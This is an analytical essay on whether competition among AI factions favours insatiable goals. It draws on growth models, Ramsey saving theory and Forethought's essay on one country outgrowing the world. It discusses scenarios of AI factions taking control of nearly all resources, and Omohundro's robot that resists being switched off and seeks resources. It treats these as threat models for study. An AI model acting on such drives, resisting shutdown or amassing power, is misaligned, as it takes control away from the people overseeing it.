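# Satiable and Insatiable Goals Among Rival AI Factions: Does Selection Favour Those That Reinvest Most?

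## What is the argument, and what must be true for it to work?

The selection argument about AI goals concerns a world in which several AI systems, or groups of them, hold power side by side for a long time. Some may have goals that a limited amount of energy, matter and computing power would satisfy, while others may have goals that more resources would always advance further. According to the argument, the systems that can always use more will reinvest more of their output in growth, outgrow the rest and end up in control of almost everything. People have made versions of the same argument about human populations, copied human minds and colonists in space.

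Suppose two such groups start out equal, each with half of the world's factories, power stations and data centres. One wants to keep a single city running well for ever. The other wants as many cities as it can get. In the first year both produce the same amount. The one-city group uses some of its output to maintain the city and has no particular use for the rest. The many-cities group builds more factories, because more factories now mean more cities later, and so it can build more than the one-city group the next year. After enough years, the one-city group has only a tiny share of the total, even though neither group has attacked the other, and it keeps that share only because the many-cities group lets it.

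A faction is one AI system, or a group of AI systems, that acts on shared goals and controls its own resources. The one-city faction's goal is satiable, meaning that beyond some amount, more resources add little or nothing. The many-cities faction's goal is insatiable, meaning that more resources always add noticeably more. A faction's reinvestment rate is the fraction of its output that it puts back into growing its productive resources, and its share is its fraction of all factions' resources. Selection is a change in which goals powerful factions hold, caused by factions growing or surviving at different rates. It can happen without any faction changing its goal, as in the example of the two city-builders.

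### Satiable factions, maximisers and pure expanders

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls satiable goals "resource-satiable". Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, imagined an AI that wants at least one "cookie", such as a small data file, in every region of space about the size of the observable universe. One cookie per region is enough. He contrasted this with hedonistic utilitarianism, the moral theory that people should bring about as much happiness as possible. On that theory, one more happy mind adds as much value to a population of ten billion as to a population of ten, so no amount of happiness is enough. The cookie example also shows that a satiable goal need not be modest, since the AI could never reach most of those regions itself.

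Writers on AI safety have mostly treated satiability as good news. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, suggested that if nobody could make AI robustly safe, people could reduce the risk by building systems whose demands took few resources to satisfy. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, calculated that paying every living person $40,000 a year out of 5% of world output would require the world economy to reach 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings. In a future that rich, they argue, satiable values should get the small share they need, because this would leave everyone else with almost as much. In the selection argument, needing so little is a disadvantage, because a satiable faction stops wanting more while its rivals are just getting started.

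A paperclip maximiser is an AI that wants there to be as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom calls it the standard example of an AI with a more or less random goal. It is insatiable, but it wants resources in order to make paperclips, so it must eventually make them, and metal bent into a paperclip cannot be part of a factory. A pure expander, which some authors call a "locust", values growth itself and never uses resources for anything else.

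A paperclip maximiser and a pure expander would both fill the universe if they could, but they have different uses for resources. Making paperclips takes resources that could have gone into growth, just as maintaining a city does. The selection argument therefore implies that pure expanders should beat paperclip maximisers too, unless the maximisers can put off making paperclips until the race is over, a possibility that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has discussed in a talk. A proof that satiable factions lose to maximisers would not settle whether maximisers lose to pure expanders, because a satiable faction may have no motive to grow at all, whereas a maximiser has the motive and only has to decide when to start making paperclips.

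### Where the idea comes from

The oldest part of the argument comes from Thomas Robert Malthus, an English economist who wrote around 1800. Malthus held that workers' living standards could not rise permanently without some control on population, because better-paid workers would raise more surviving children and the extra workers would push wages back down. His claim was about total numbers and did not distinguish between kinds of families. Charles Darwin, who read Malthus in 1838, argued that if the members of a population vary and their offspring inherit the variation, the types that leave the most offspring come to make up most of the population. Most of the selection argument follows the same reasoning, with capital in place of offspring and goals in place of inherited traits.

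Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, applied the idea to minds that people might one day copy onto computers. Bostrom argues that Malthus's prediction has looked wrong for two centuries for two reasons that may not last: most people do not want as many children as they could have, and humans reproduce slowly. A copied mind could duplicate itself almost at once, and a population of such minds might double in days. No economy could grow that fast, so average income would fall until it barely covered the cost of running a mind. Minds that do nothing but work would then outcompete those that spend time on jokes, art, sport and friendship, which Bostrom calls eudaemonic agents.

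Bostrom considers one way that play and art might survive selection. Some apparently useless behaviour brings a net benefit as a signal, as a peacock's tail does by showing that its owner is fit enough to carry it. If play and art worked like that, devoting resources to them would be a kind of investment. Bostrom is sceptical, partly because advanced minds could hire an auditor to inspect their qualities directly, which may take far fewer resources than a display.

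His eudaemonic agents fall behind because they spend on things other than growth, whether or not they would ever have enough art or friendship. That means they are not quite satiable factions. His contest is closer to one between a paperclip maximiser and a pure expander, with friendship in place of paperclips. The claim that satiable goals in particular lose out also requires that factions save less once they have enough.

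The best-known popular version of the idea is the blogger Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), which collects what he calls multipolar traps, situations that everyone in them dislikes but nobody can escape by acting alone. In one, a thousand fish farms share a lake. Each earns $1,000 a month, and each produces waste that lowers every farm's income by $1. A filter costs $300 a month. If all the farms run filters, each makes $700. The first owner to switch off the filter makes $999 while the others make $699, so the others follow. Once four hundred have switched off their filters, the first defector makes $600 and the owners who still filter make $300. In another example, rats on a fertile island lounge about and make art until the island fills up. Rats that do nothing but eat and breed then replace the artists.

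A selection argument needs some types to grow or survive while others do not, so an incentive to behave badly is not enough. Only the rats illustrate selection. The fish farmers change what they do after looking at their neighbours' accounts, but the same thousand owners are there at the end.

Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. Its main historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same amount of land than hunter-gatherers did, so they had larger populations and tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were less well fed and had more disease. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. To argue that this could happen in future, Assadi draws on Robin Hanson's model of space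 colonisation, in which colonists who use resources for anything besides spreading gradually lose out to those who don't. Dan Hendrycks has since argued that natural selection would act on AI systems themselves.

The farming case is good evidence that faster-growing groups can beat more comfortable ones when they compete for land, but it is weaker evidence about goals. Farming spread partly as a technique that many foragers adopted, and nothing suggests that the first farmers wanted more from life than their neighbours did. Assadi's definition also fits the two-faction story poorly. If a faction that wants as many cities as possible holds half the world's power, a world full of its cities is exactly what that faction would have chosen. The definition fits much better if a tiny minority of pure expanders defeats everyone else.

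Assadi also considers the objection that wasteful practices are still common. Many countries, for instance, restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Assadi replies that technology now changes too fast for selection to take full effect. A practice that is advantageous at one level of technology has no time to spread before the next level arrives. If technical progress slowed permanently, selection would have enough time. This reply is coherent, but it means that recent history can do little to confirm the argument either.

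### The six premises

Spelled out, the argument rests on six claims, and a failure in any one of them would be enough to stop it.

1. Factions differ in their goals. If all powerful AI systems came from one design and shared one set of goals, faster growth by one of them would move power around without changing what the power served. The premise would also fail if every faction were satiable and stayed so. Bostrom's 2004 essay gives reasons not to count on that. Error-correcting codes might prevent random copying mistakes in digital minds, but learning and new combinations of parts could still turn out an agent bent on growth, and ruling this out might take a completely static society. Some people alive today, he adds, would gladly copy themselves many times over if they could. A small minority is enough to start the process, so this is probably the easiest premise to grant.

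2. Goals fix reinvestment. Satiable factions have to reinvest less than insatiable ones, and the story of the two cities simply took this for granted. A satiable faction might grow as fast as it can out of fear of its neighbours. An insatiable one might be impatient and spend its output now. Bostrom himself expects that powers who foresee defeat may give up their leisure before anyone forces them to. He counts that as a loss, since the leisure is gone. As far as control is concerned it is an escape, because a faction that saves as much as its rival can keep its share and its goals as well. Writers on AI call this strategy-stealing: copying a rival's way of gaining power while keeping one's own goals for later.

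3. Reinvestment fixes growth. In the simplest case a faction's growth rate is its reinvestment rate multiplied by its return, the yearly output from one unit of productive resources. The premise needs returns to be roughly equal across factions. A satiable faction with twice the return could reinvest half as large a fraction and keep pace. Physical limits matter too. Bostrom notes that even colonists who spread in all directions at the speed of light would gain resources only at a rate that rises with the square of time, while a population that copies itself freely grows exponentially. Once growth meets a ceiling of that kind, a faction that puts in more no longer gets proportionately more out.

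4. Growth fixes power. Bostrom separates two ways of losing to a faster-growing rival. The rival may take the slower type's resources until the slower type dies out. Or the slower type may live on, perhaps in undiminished numbers, while its fraction of the world's wealth shrinks for ever. He regards both as disasters, because he cares about the slower type's way of life and would like much more of the universe to go to it. A faction with a satiable goal has no such regret. Its city runs as well on a billionth of the world as on half of it, provided that nobody comes to take the city away. For such a faction the premise comes down to whether large neighbours can seize what small ones own, and whether they would bother. Bostrom doubts that slow growers could hold out indefinitely. He does grant that thinking agents, unlike plants competing for the same soil, can form alliances, and that a weak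 party might bargain its way into the winning one and be safe there if the members can bind themselves permanently.

5. Goals persist as factions grow. A faction that starts out wanting more cities and ends up wanting a quiet life has carried no insatiable goal to power. AI systems may be better than people at keeping their goals, since, as Assadi points out, they need not age or die, can store their values with error correction, and might go back to an earlier version of themselves if they notice a change. Yet Assadi also thinks that competition could alter goals from within. Digital minds under pressure to do their jobs well might shed any aim that does not help, much as whales lost their feet. The effect on the argument depends on which way goals tend to drift. Drift towards growth would turn satiable factions into expanders without any contest between the two. Drift away from growth would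 keep producing satiable factions out of expanders, and the outcome would then depend on whether selection works faster than drift.

6. Nothing outside the competition stops it. Bostrom argues that only a "singleton" could, by which he means a world order with a single decision-making power at the top. It might be a world government, a stable alliance, or even a moral code that people everywhere enforce, and it could tax the agents that only grow and subsidise the others. A local power that tried the same policy would fall behind its neighbours. Assadi is less strict and names three conditions, any of which could in principle hold competition off. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that nobody wants. Strong coordination among many powers could achieve the same by agreement. Or defence could be so much easier than attack that each power can ignore the competition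 and live as it likes.

Strong defence weakens Bostrom's claim that only a world order could protect factions, at least for satiable ones. A faction that can hold its own territory with few resources doesn't need that protection. It would still lose the race for unclaimed resources, but a satiable faction has no use for them.

Assadi uses the three conditions to estimate roughly how likely an evolutionary future is. Anyone who believes that such a future is inevitable without them can multiply three probabilities: that no world government forms, that strong coordination is then also missing, and that defence is not strong enough either. Even odds at each step would give one chance in eight. Assadi recommends no particular figures and treats the product as a lower bound, since competition might win out even where one of the conditions holds. But the bound depends on an evolutionary future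 being inevitable without the conditions. If satiable factions reinvest as much as their rivals and earn the same return, a world with no government, no treaties and weak defences could last a very long time without power shifting from one kind of goal to the other.

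## How fast does a higher reinvestment rate change the balance?

With an allowance for wear, the premise that reinvestment fixes growth becomes a short formula. If a faction reinvests a fraction s of its output at a return of r, and a fraction δ of its productive resources K wears out each year, its growth rate g is

g = sr − δ.

With a return of 20% and wear of 5%, a faction that reinvests 90% of its output grows by 13% a year, and one that reinvests 60% grows by 7%.

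If two factions have the same return and the same wear, the wear drops out of the comparison and only the gap between their reinvestment rates matters. After t years the ratio of their resources is

K₁/K₂ = (starting ratio) × exp((s₁ − s₂)rt),

where exp stands for continuous compounding. However small the gap, the ratio keeps growing exponentially for as long as the gap lasts. Faction 1's share of the total, x, changes at the speed

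dx/dt = x(1 − x)(g₁ − g₂).

Because of the term x(1 − x), a tiny faction gains share slowly at first. It gains fastest when it holds half of the total, then slows again as its rival's share shrinks.

If a faction starts with 1% of all resources and reinvests 90% of its output, while a rival holds the other 99% and reinvests 60%, the small faction has to make up a factor of 99 to draw level. The natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.595, so this takes 4.595 / (0.3r) years, where r is the annual return. That is about 306 years at a return of 5%, 77 years at 20% and 15 years at 100%. The table adds two variations, one with a much smaller starting share and one with a rival that reinvests more.

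| Return | Years from 1% to half, rival reinvests 60% | Years from one millionth to half, rival reinvests 60% | Years from 1% to half, rival reinvests 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 306 | 921 | 1,838 |
| 20% | 77 | 230 | 460 |
| 100% | 15 | 46 | 92 |

A faction that starts ten thousand times smaller than one with a 1% share needs only three times as long to reach half. Even a very rare type could therefore matter eventually, but this can take a long time. At a 5% return, the faction that began with 1% has only 4.3% after a century. Once it reaches half, it needs another 306 years to reach 99%.

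If both factions earn a higher return, the small one catches up sooner, but the total growth required stays the same. Ignoring wear, their combined resources must grow about 19,400-fold before the small faction holds half, whether that takes three centuries or fifteen years. Anything that lowers r along the way, such as a shortage of energy or land, delays the catch-up or prevents it. The rival that reinvests 60% can also keep pace by earning a 30% return while the small faction earns 20%.

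### When extra saving raises the level and not the growth rate

So far r has stayed the same however many machines a faction owns. In the economies people have lived in, r falls as an owner adds machines. A workshop with ten workers gets a lot out of its tenth lathe, but its thirtieth mostly stands idle.

Robert Solow's *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* (1956) set out what became the standard model of this situation. A community saves a constant fraction of its output and adds the savings to its capital, but it needs labour as well as capital to produce anything. In a common version, the workforce is fixed and output is proportional to K^(1/3), where K is capital. The exponent is the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, which is traditionally set at one third.

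Capital stops growing once new investment only replaces what wears out. In suitable units, that happens when sK^(1/3) = δK, which gives K = (s/δ)^(3/2) and an output of (s/δ)^(1/2). Doubling the saving rate therefore multiplies long-run output by √2, an increase of about 41%. Growth speeds up while the community builds its extra machines, then stops, and the gap between the thrifty community and its neighbour stays constant. Economists call this a level effect, as opposed to a growth effect, which would keep widening the gap.

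Suppose the two factions start at a ratio of 1 to 99, and each has a fixed workforce in proportion to its starting size. If the small faction reinvests 90% and the large one 60%, the small faction's share levels off at about 1.8% of the capital and 1.2% of the output.

The historical evidence fits diminishing returns fairly well, though it doesn't rule out an effect larger than 41%. Mankiw, Romer and Weil tested an extended version of Solow's model on data from many countries. They found that, after allowing for differences in population growth and investment, countries converged at about the rate the model predicts. Mankiw (1992) argued that the traditional capital share is too low because it leaves out human capital (people's education and skills). He put the combined share of physical and human capital at about 80% of national income, and concluded that high saving could raise growth for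 many decades.

In general, long-run output is proportional to s raised to the power α/(1 − α), where α is the share of income that goes to inputs a faction can build up by saving.

| Share of income going to inputs a faction can build up | Effect of doubling the reinvestment rate on long-run output | Long-run output at 90% reinvestment, relative to 60% |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.41 times | 1.22 times |
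| Four fifths | 16 times | 5.1 times |
| All of it | The gap never stops widening | The gap never stops widening |

The second row assumes that a faction invests more in skills as well as in machines. Even then, a faction that began with 1% of the capital would finish with only about 7%. The adjustment would also be slow. If capital wears out at 5% a year, half of the adjustment takes about 21 years when the capital share is one third, and about 69 years when it is four fifths. Someone who watched the second case for a few decades could easily think the growth would never stop.

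### Machines that build machines

The first two rows of the table have a ceiling because factories can't produce people, and doubling the number of machines without doubling the number of workers gives less than double the output. An AI faction may not have this problem. If computers do the thinking and robots do the manual work, the faction can use its output to buy more workers as well as more machines. Doubling everything then doubles output, so r stays constant and the exponential formula applies again.

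The third row of the table requires more than capable software. If AI systems design chips but depend on human electricians to install them, electricians are still a scarce input, and a faction with more chips than they can install faces diminishing returns. Land and ore are limited too. So a thriftier faction's advantage could grow without limit only at a later stage of automation than the one at which AI can do most office work.

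Some people expect even stronger effects because they think returns are increasing, meaning that doubling all inputs more than doubles output. They usually point to research, since a larger economy can afford more of it and every factory can use the same discovery at little extra cost. With increasing returns, r rises as a faction grows, so a faction can pull ahead of a rival simply because it started out larger.

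### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies this reasoning to nations. Forethought, an organisation that researches the effects of advanced AI, presents the essay as speculative and notes that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth very much. The essay covers only economics, not whether other countries would use force to stop the leader.

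In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies both grow exponentially at that rate, one that starts eight times larger stays eight times larger. Forethought argues that this would change after artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in the essay's scenario automates physical as well as mental work. Countries could then spend output on more labour, which would produce more output, and so on. The essay represents this with the equation

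Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Under this equation, a country with twice the output of another also grows twice as fast. Suppose two countries start with 60% and 40% of the total. By the time the larger one has grown tenfold, it is six times the size of the smaller. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, it is 51 times the size. Neither country has saved a larger fraction of its output than the other. The equation reaches infinity at a finite date, so it can describe only a limited period before something slows growth down.

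Increasing returns of this kind disadvantage small expanders. If a faction's growth rate is proportional to its size multiplied by its reinvestment rate, a faction that reinvests 90% outgrows one that reinvests 60% only if it starts with more than 40% of their combined size. If it starts with 1%, it falls further behind every year.

That result depends on each faction growing in isolation, and trade is the first objection Forethought considers. The United States has about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading, the other 75% could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow everyone else without trading with them. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and by the essay's estimate a similar rise would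 take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country can make everything it needs, however, and the steps in making advanced chips are spread across the world. Forethought imagines that a sudden end to trade might temporarily cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level. The leader would still be ahead, and if output were doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

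Forethought finds it harder to answer the objection that other countries would copy the leader's technology. China and Japan grew faster than the United States for long periods in the 20th century, partly because adopting a technology is easier than inventing it. Most of the world's factories and workers are also outside the United States. American AI companies competing for business would have good reason to help German manufacturers, for example, build robots in Germany, and those robots could build more robots there. Forethought concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology spreading. It is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

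A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying would become much rarer once AI systems replaced the people who know the secrets. On this view, even a small nation with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow everyone if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a reasonable answer to the problem of spies, but it does less to address the German robots, because a country that sells its AI's work abroad helps build foreign industry without leaking anything.

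The outcome depends heavily on whether discoveries spread between factions. If they spread quickly, the return r rises for every faction together, so differences in reinvestment again decide which one wins, and the higher return makes the crossing come sooner. If each faction keeps its discoveries to itself, the largest can win even if it saves less. So a rare pure expander does best when trade is open and copying is easy, although people who worry about one usually imagine different conditions.

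Forethought raises another obstacle to outgrowing the rest. If 100 people controlled equal parts of the economy, 51 of them could form a bloc and leave the other 49 behind, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first bloc. Forethought doubts that this worry would stop a bloc with a shared ideology, or one whose members could use AI to make binding commitments.

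Competition for unclaimed resources could also change countries' shares of output, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If every country takes new resources in proportion to its existing output, the shares stay the same, although a temporary lead may become permanent. The gap would widen only if the largest country took more than its proportional share, and Forethought leaves open whether that would happen in space.

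The essay ends by considering whether a single company could do the same. The company would first need a monopoly on the most advanced AI. Forethought then supposes that it acquires $1 trillion of physical capital and has nine months before competitors catch up. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion, more than the roughly $400 trillion in the rest of the world. But Forethought estimates that physical capital would take about a year to double soon after AGI, and at that rate nine doublings would take nine years. Forethought adds in a later note that the scenario is more plausible if AI systems have by then rapidly improved their own software. The company would also need a source for its first $1 trillion, since it would be unlikely to have saved that much from its own earnings.

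### Growing on other people's money

In the share equation, a faction can invest only what it has produced. Real companies can invest much more than they produce by borrowing or selling shares. Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude, is a recent example, as shown in the accounts it published in October and November 2026, before it listed its shares.

In 2025 Anthropic's computing costs were 160% of its revenue, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Some of that computing served paying customers, so the figure isn't a reinvestment rate, but a company relying only on its own revenue could not have covered those costs. In the first half of 2026 the figure fell to 55%. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion, more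 than twelve times the figure a year earlier. The company still made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts and a $2 billion charge for matching donations.

By then Anthropic had also promised to spend about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure and much of it many years away. That is 27 times its revenue for the first nine months of 2026, which was $33.2 billion according to *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026). About $70 billion is due within twelve months, roughly a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter pace. Outside investors also supplied $65 billion in May, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, and the share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut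 after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026).

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, explains that most of the company's $23.3 billion net loss for the quarter was an accounting charge, which arose because its convertible notes had risen in value. The loss therefore doesn't show that Anthropic was burning through its investors' cash. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, and that its cash flow in the first half of the year was positive. So far, outside finance has mattered at least as much through other companies' spending as through investors' money. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent only $482 million on its own property and equipment, but by the end of June it had signed about $321 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub explains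 that other companies own the capacity and can finance it because Anthropic has promised to pay.

Borrowing can make up for a lower reinvestment rate, as a small change to the running example shows. Suppose both factions earn a return of 20%, and the one that reinvests 60% borrows as much as it already owns, at 10% interest. For every 100 units of its own, it now runs 200, earns 40 and pays 10 in interest. It reinvests 60% of the remaining 30, which is 18. A faction that reinvests 90% and borrows nothing also adds 18 for every 100 units it owns. Ignoring wear, the two grow at the same rate, so the faction that reinvests more gains no share.

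But borrowing makes a faction more fragile. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time while its computing bills remain. Borrowing also makes a faction depend on its rivals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, invest in it, buy its products and compete with it. Anthropic warns, in the same report, that they could put their own computing needs first. A lender that wanted to stop a faction from growing could refuse to renew its loan.

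Investors do not always control the goals of the company they fund. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share, held by a company the founders organised, that carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters but no right to profits. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can choose most of the board. If AI factions could make similar arrangements and lenders trusted them to repay, a faction could grow quickly on others' savings and keep its own goals. The lender might even be a satiable faction with spare output, which would then have a claim on part of the borrower's growth, provided it could still collect once the borrower had become much larger.

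## Do satiable goals lead to less reinvestment?

The examples so far gave each faction a reinvestment rate without deriving it from the faction's goal. Economists have a theory of how much an agent should save given what it wants, and the earliest version of that theory assumed an agent with a satiable goal.

### Saving until there is enough

Frank Ramsey's *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928) is about how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey, a young Cambridge philosopher, supposed that economic means can give a community only so much satisfaction per year, and he called the highest attainable level Bliss. His community lasts for ever and has no time preference, so it cares about satisfaction a century from now as much as about satisfaction today. Its best plan follows the rule

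saving = (Bliss − present utility) / marginal utility,

where utility is satisfaction per year and marginal utility is the satisfaction that one more pound of spending would add.

John Maynard Keynes showed Ramsey a short way to derive the rule. Suppose the community is saving £100 a year. If it spends one extra pound, it reaches every later stage a hundredth of a year later than planned. It therefore swaps a hundredth of a year at Bliss for a hundredth of a year at its present level. On the best plan, the satisfaction lost in this swap equals the satisfaction gained from the extra pound. Otherwise the community would gain by saving a little more or a little less.

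Ramsey tried the rule on a family with an income of £500. On his made-up scale, spending £200 a year gives 3 units of satisfaction, and spending £5,000 gives 8, which is Bliss. At £200 the family is 5 units short of Bliss, and spending another pound would add about 1/60 of a unit. Dividing 5 by 1/60 gives £300, so the family should spend £200 and save £300, or 60% of its income. Ramsey admitted that this was far more than anyone would normally suggest. The family is satiable, but it saves heavily because it is still far from Bliss.

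A simple case shows the whole path. Suppose satisfaction peaks when a faction spends c* a year, and falls short of Bliss by an amount proportional to the square of the gap between c* and present spending c. Ramsey's rule then becomes

saving = (c* − c)/2.

Since income is spending plus saving, the amount saved also equals c* minus income. A faction whose income is half of c* saves all of it. At three quarters of c* it saves a third of its income, at nine tenths it saves 11%, and at c* it saves nothing. HET Website's *The Ramsey Exercise* explains that saving shrinks towards zero as the community approaches Bliss, so the faction's income never quite reaches c*. At a return of 20%, the gap between income and c* halves about every three and a half years.

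Compare this faction with a rival that always reinvests half of its output. The satiable faction reinvests a larger fraction than the rival until its income reaches two thirds of c*. How long that takes depends on how much is "enough". Suppose both start with an income of 1, earn 20%, and lose nothing to wear.

If c* is 10, the rival overtakes after about 23 years. If c* is a million, the satiable faction saves everything for the first 66 years, by which time its income is 500,000 and its rival's is about 700. The rival then needs about another 72 years to catch up. Bostrom's AI that wants one cookie in every region of space also has a satiable goal, but it might keep reinvesting for longer than any race lasts.

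So a satiable goal with a finite c* does eventually lead to less reinvestment, as the selection argument requires. But this happens only once the faction is nearly rich enough to satisfy its goal, and before then it may reinvest more than a faction with an insatiable goal.

### Patience is a different property

Ramsey's community saves so much partly because it is perfectly patient. To see what patience does separately, economists usually replace the satiation point with a utility function in which marginal utility falls smoothly and never reaches zero. With a constant return, the best reinvestment rate is then

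s = (r − ρ)/(ηr).

Here r is the return, ρ is time preference, and η is the percentage by which marginal utility falls when spending rises by 1%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019), by the economist Partha Dasgupta, derives the formula from what an agent requires in order to save. A unit saved earns r. The agent wants ρ for waiting, plus ηg if its spending grows at a rate g, because it will be richer later and each unit will then be worth less to it. On the best plan r = ρ + ηg, so spending grows at (r − ρ)/η a year. Productive resources grow at sr and must keep pace with spending, so s = (r − ρ)/(ηr).

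If η is greater than 1, utility has a ceiling. With η = 2, for example, doubling spending halves the remaining distance to Bliss. If η is 1 or less, there is no ceiling, and with η = 1 every doubling adds the same amount of satisfaction as the last. (η also governs how much an agent dislikes risk, which starts to matter when returns are uncertain, and some researchers have proposed training AIs to value extra resources less and less.)

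Suppose the return is 20%. A patient faction with satiable goals (ρ = 0, η = 2) reinvests 50% of its output. Ramsey's rule gives the same answer, because the faction's distance to Bliss is 1/c and its marginal utility is 1/c², so it saves as much as it consumes. An impatient faction with insatiable goals (ρ = 15%, η = 1) reinvests only 25%. The patient faction grows at 10% a year and the impatient one at 5%, so the patient faction doubles its size relative to the other about every 14 years.

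Satiability and patience can therefore come in any combination, and the table gives the reinvestment rate for each at a return of 20%.

| Goal | Patient | Impatient (ρ = 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| Satiable: utility has a ceiling (η = 2) | 50% | 12.5% |
| Insatiable: utility has no ceiling (η = 1) | Close to 100% | 25% |

Among equally patient factions, the insatiable ones reinvest about twice as much. But patience makes a larger difference in this example, where an insatiable faction falls behind a perfectly patient satiable one once its time preference exceeds 10%. If its time preference exceeds the return, the formula gives a negative number, and the faction runs down what it owns despite its insatiable goals.

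When ρ = 0 and η = 1, the formula gives exactly 100%, rather than close to 100%, so the faction would never spend anything. No best plan exists, because whatever date the faction picks to start spending, a later one looks better. Ramsey avoided this problem by assuming a ceiling, which let him minimise a finite total shortfall from Bliss instead of comparing infinite sums. With even a little impatience, there is a best plan again. At ρ = 0.1%, the faction reinvests 99.5%, so it would be hard to tell from a pure expander from the outside.

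Dasgupta's own figures, from the economics of climate change, show how sensitive saving is to ρ. William Nordhaus and Nicholas Stern made the same assumption about appetite (η = 1), but Nordhaus set time preference at 3% a year and Stern at 0.1%. With a return of 5%, Nordhaus's values imply that society should save 40% of its output, and Stern's imply 98%, a figure Dasgupta calls outlandish.

Near the end of his paper, Ramsey described an even purer case, in which every family could reach Bliss on the same finite income and families differ only in how heavily they discount the future. In the long run, families whose time preference is below the rate of interest live at Bliss, and the others fall to bare subsistence. Since all the families are equally satiable, only their differing patience explains why some end up rich.

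The selection argument could still work if satiable AIs also tended to be impatient, and there is some reason to expect that. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, considers which unintended motives developers could easily satisfy. Redwood thinks the most notable candidate is a desire for a high score on the current task, without a desire to influence later models. An AI that wanted only this would be both easy to satisfy and impatient. But it would be a poor model of a faction that holds power for centuries, since it would hardly care whether the faction existed next year.

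### A fixed bill or a share of income

In the formula for s, spending rises in proportion to wealth, but the upkeep of a single city doesn't, and this difference matters a great deal over time.

Suppose three factions each start with wealth of 100 and earn 20% a year, again without wear. Every year, one spends nothing, one spends 10, and one spends half of its income. The last two both spend 10 in the first year, when their income is 20.

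| Years | Spends nothing | Spends 10 a year | Spends half of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 739 | 419 | 272 |
| 20 | 5,460 | 2,780 | 739 |
| 50 | 2.2 million | 1.1 million | 14,841 |

The faction with the fixed bill can treat 50 of its original 100 as an endowment, which yields 10 a year and pays the bill for ever. The other 50 grows at the full rate. The faction therefore ends up with half the wealth it would have had without the bill, but this is a one-time loss. Against a single rival that started equal and spends nothing, its share settles at a third instead of a half. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that factions which care only about growth gain a one-time advantage of this kind. The faction that spends half of its income loses share to the rival that spends nothing every year. After 50 years it has less than 1% of their combined wealth, and its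 share keeps falling towards zero.

In general, a fixed bill costs a faction the fraction

yearly spending / (return × starting wealth).

A faction that needs only 0.1 a year for its city gives up half a percent of its final wealth, while one that needs 20 a year can't grow at all. A modest, satiable goal is therefore among those that reduce a faction's final wealth least over a long competition, provided the faction starts out rich compared with its needs and reinvests everything left over.

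The faction needs only part of its resources to meet its goal, but that alone gives it no reason to reinvest the rest. Once the endowment covers the city's upkeep, more factories don't help maintain the city. If the faction keeps building them, it must have another reason. Writers on AI have proposed two: greater wealth might help the faction keep the city safe, or the faction might also want something else.

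### Resources as security

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies, including protecting themselves and acquiring resources, almost whatever their goals, unless someone deliberately counteracted them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) illustrates these tendencies with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot will resist being switched off because it could then play no more chess, and it will try to get more space, time, energy and matter because they would help it play.

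But a robot that always wants more chess is insatiable, and it isn't obvious how much of Omohundro's argument applies to one that wanted to win ten games and has already won them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) states his claim mathematically, which makes it possible to check. It divides a model universe into regions and gives an AI a preference about the final state of each. The AI can leave a region alone, or it can carry out a plan there that returns all the resources it uses and produces more.

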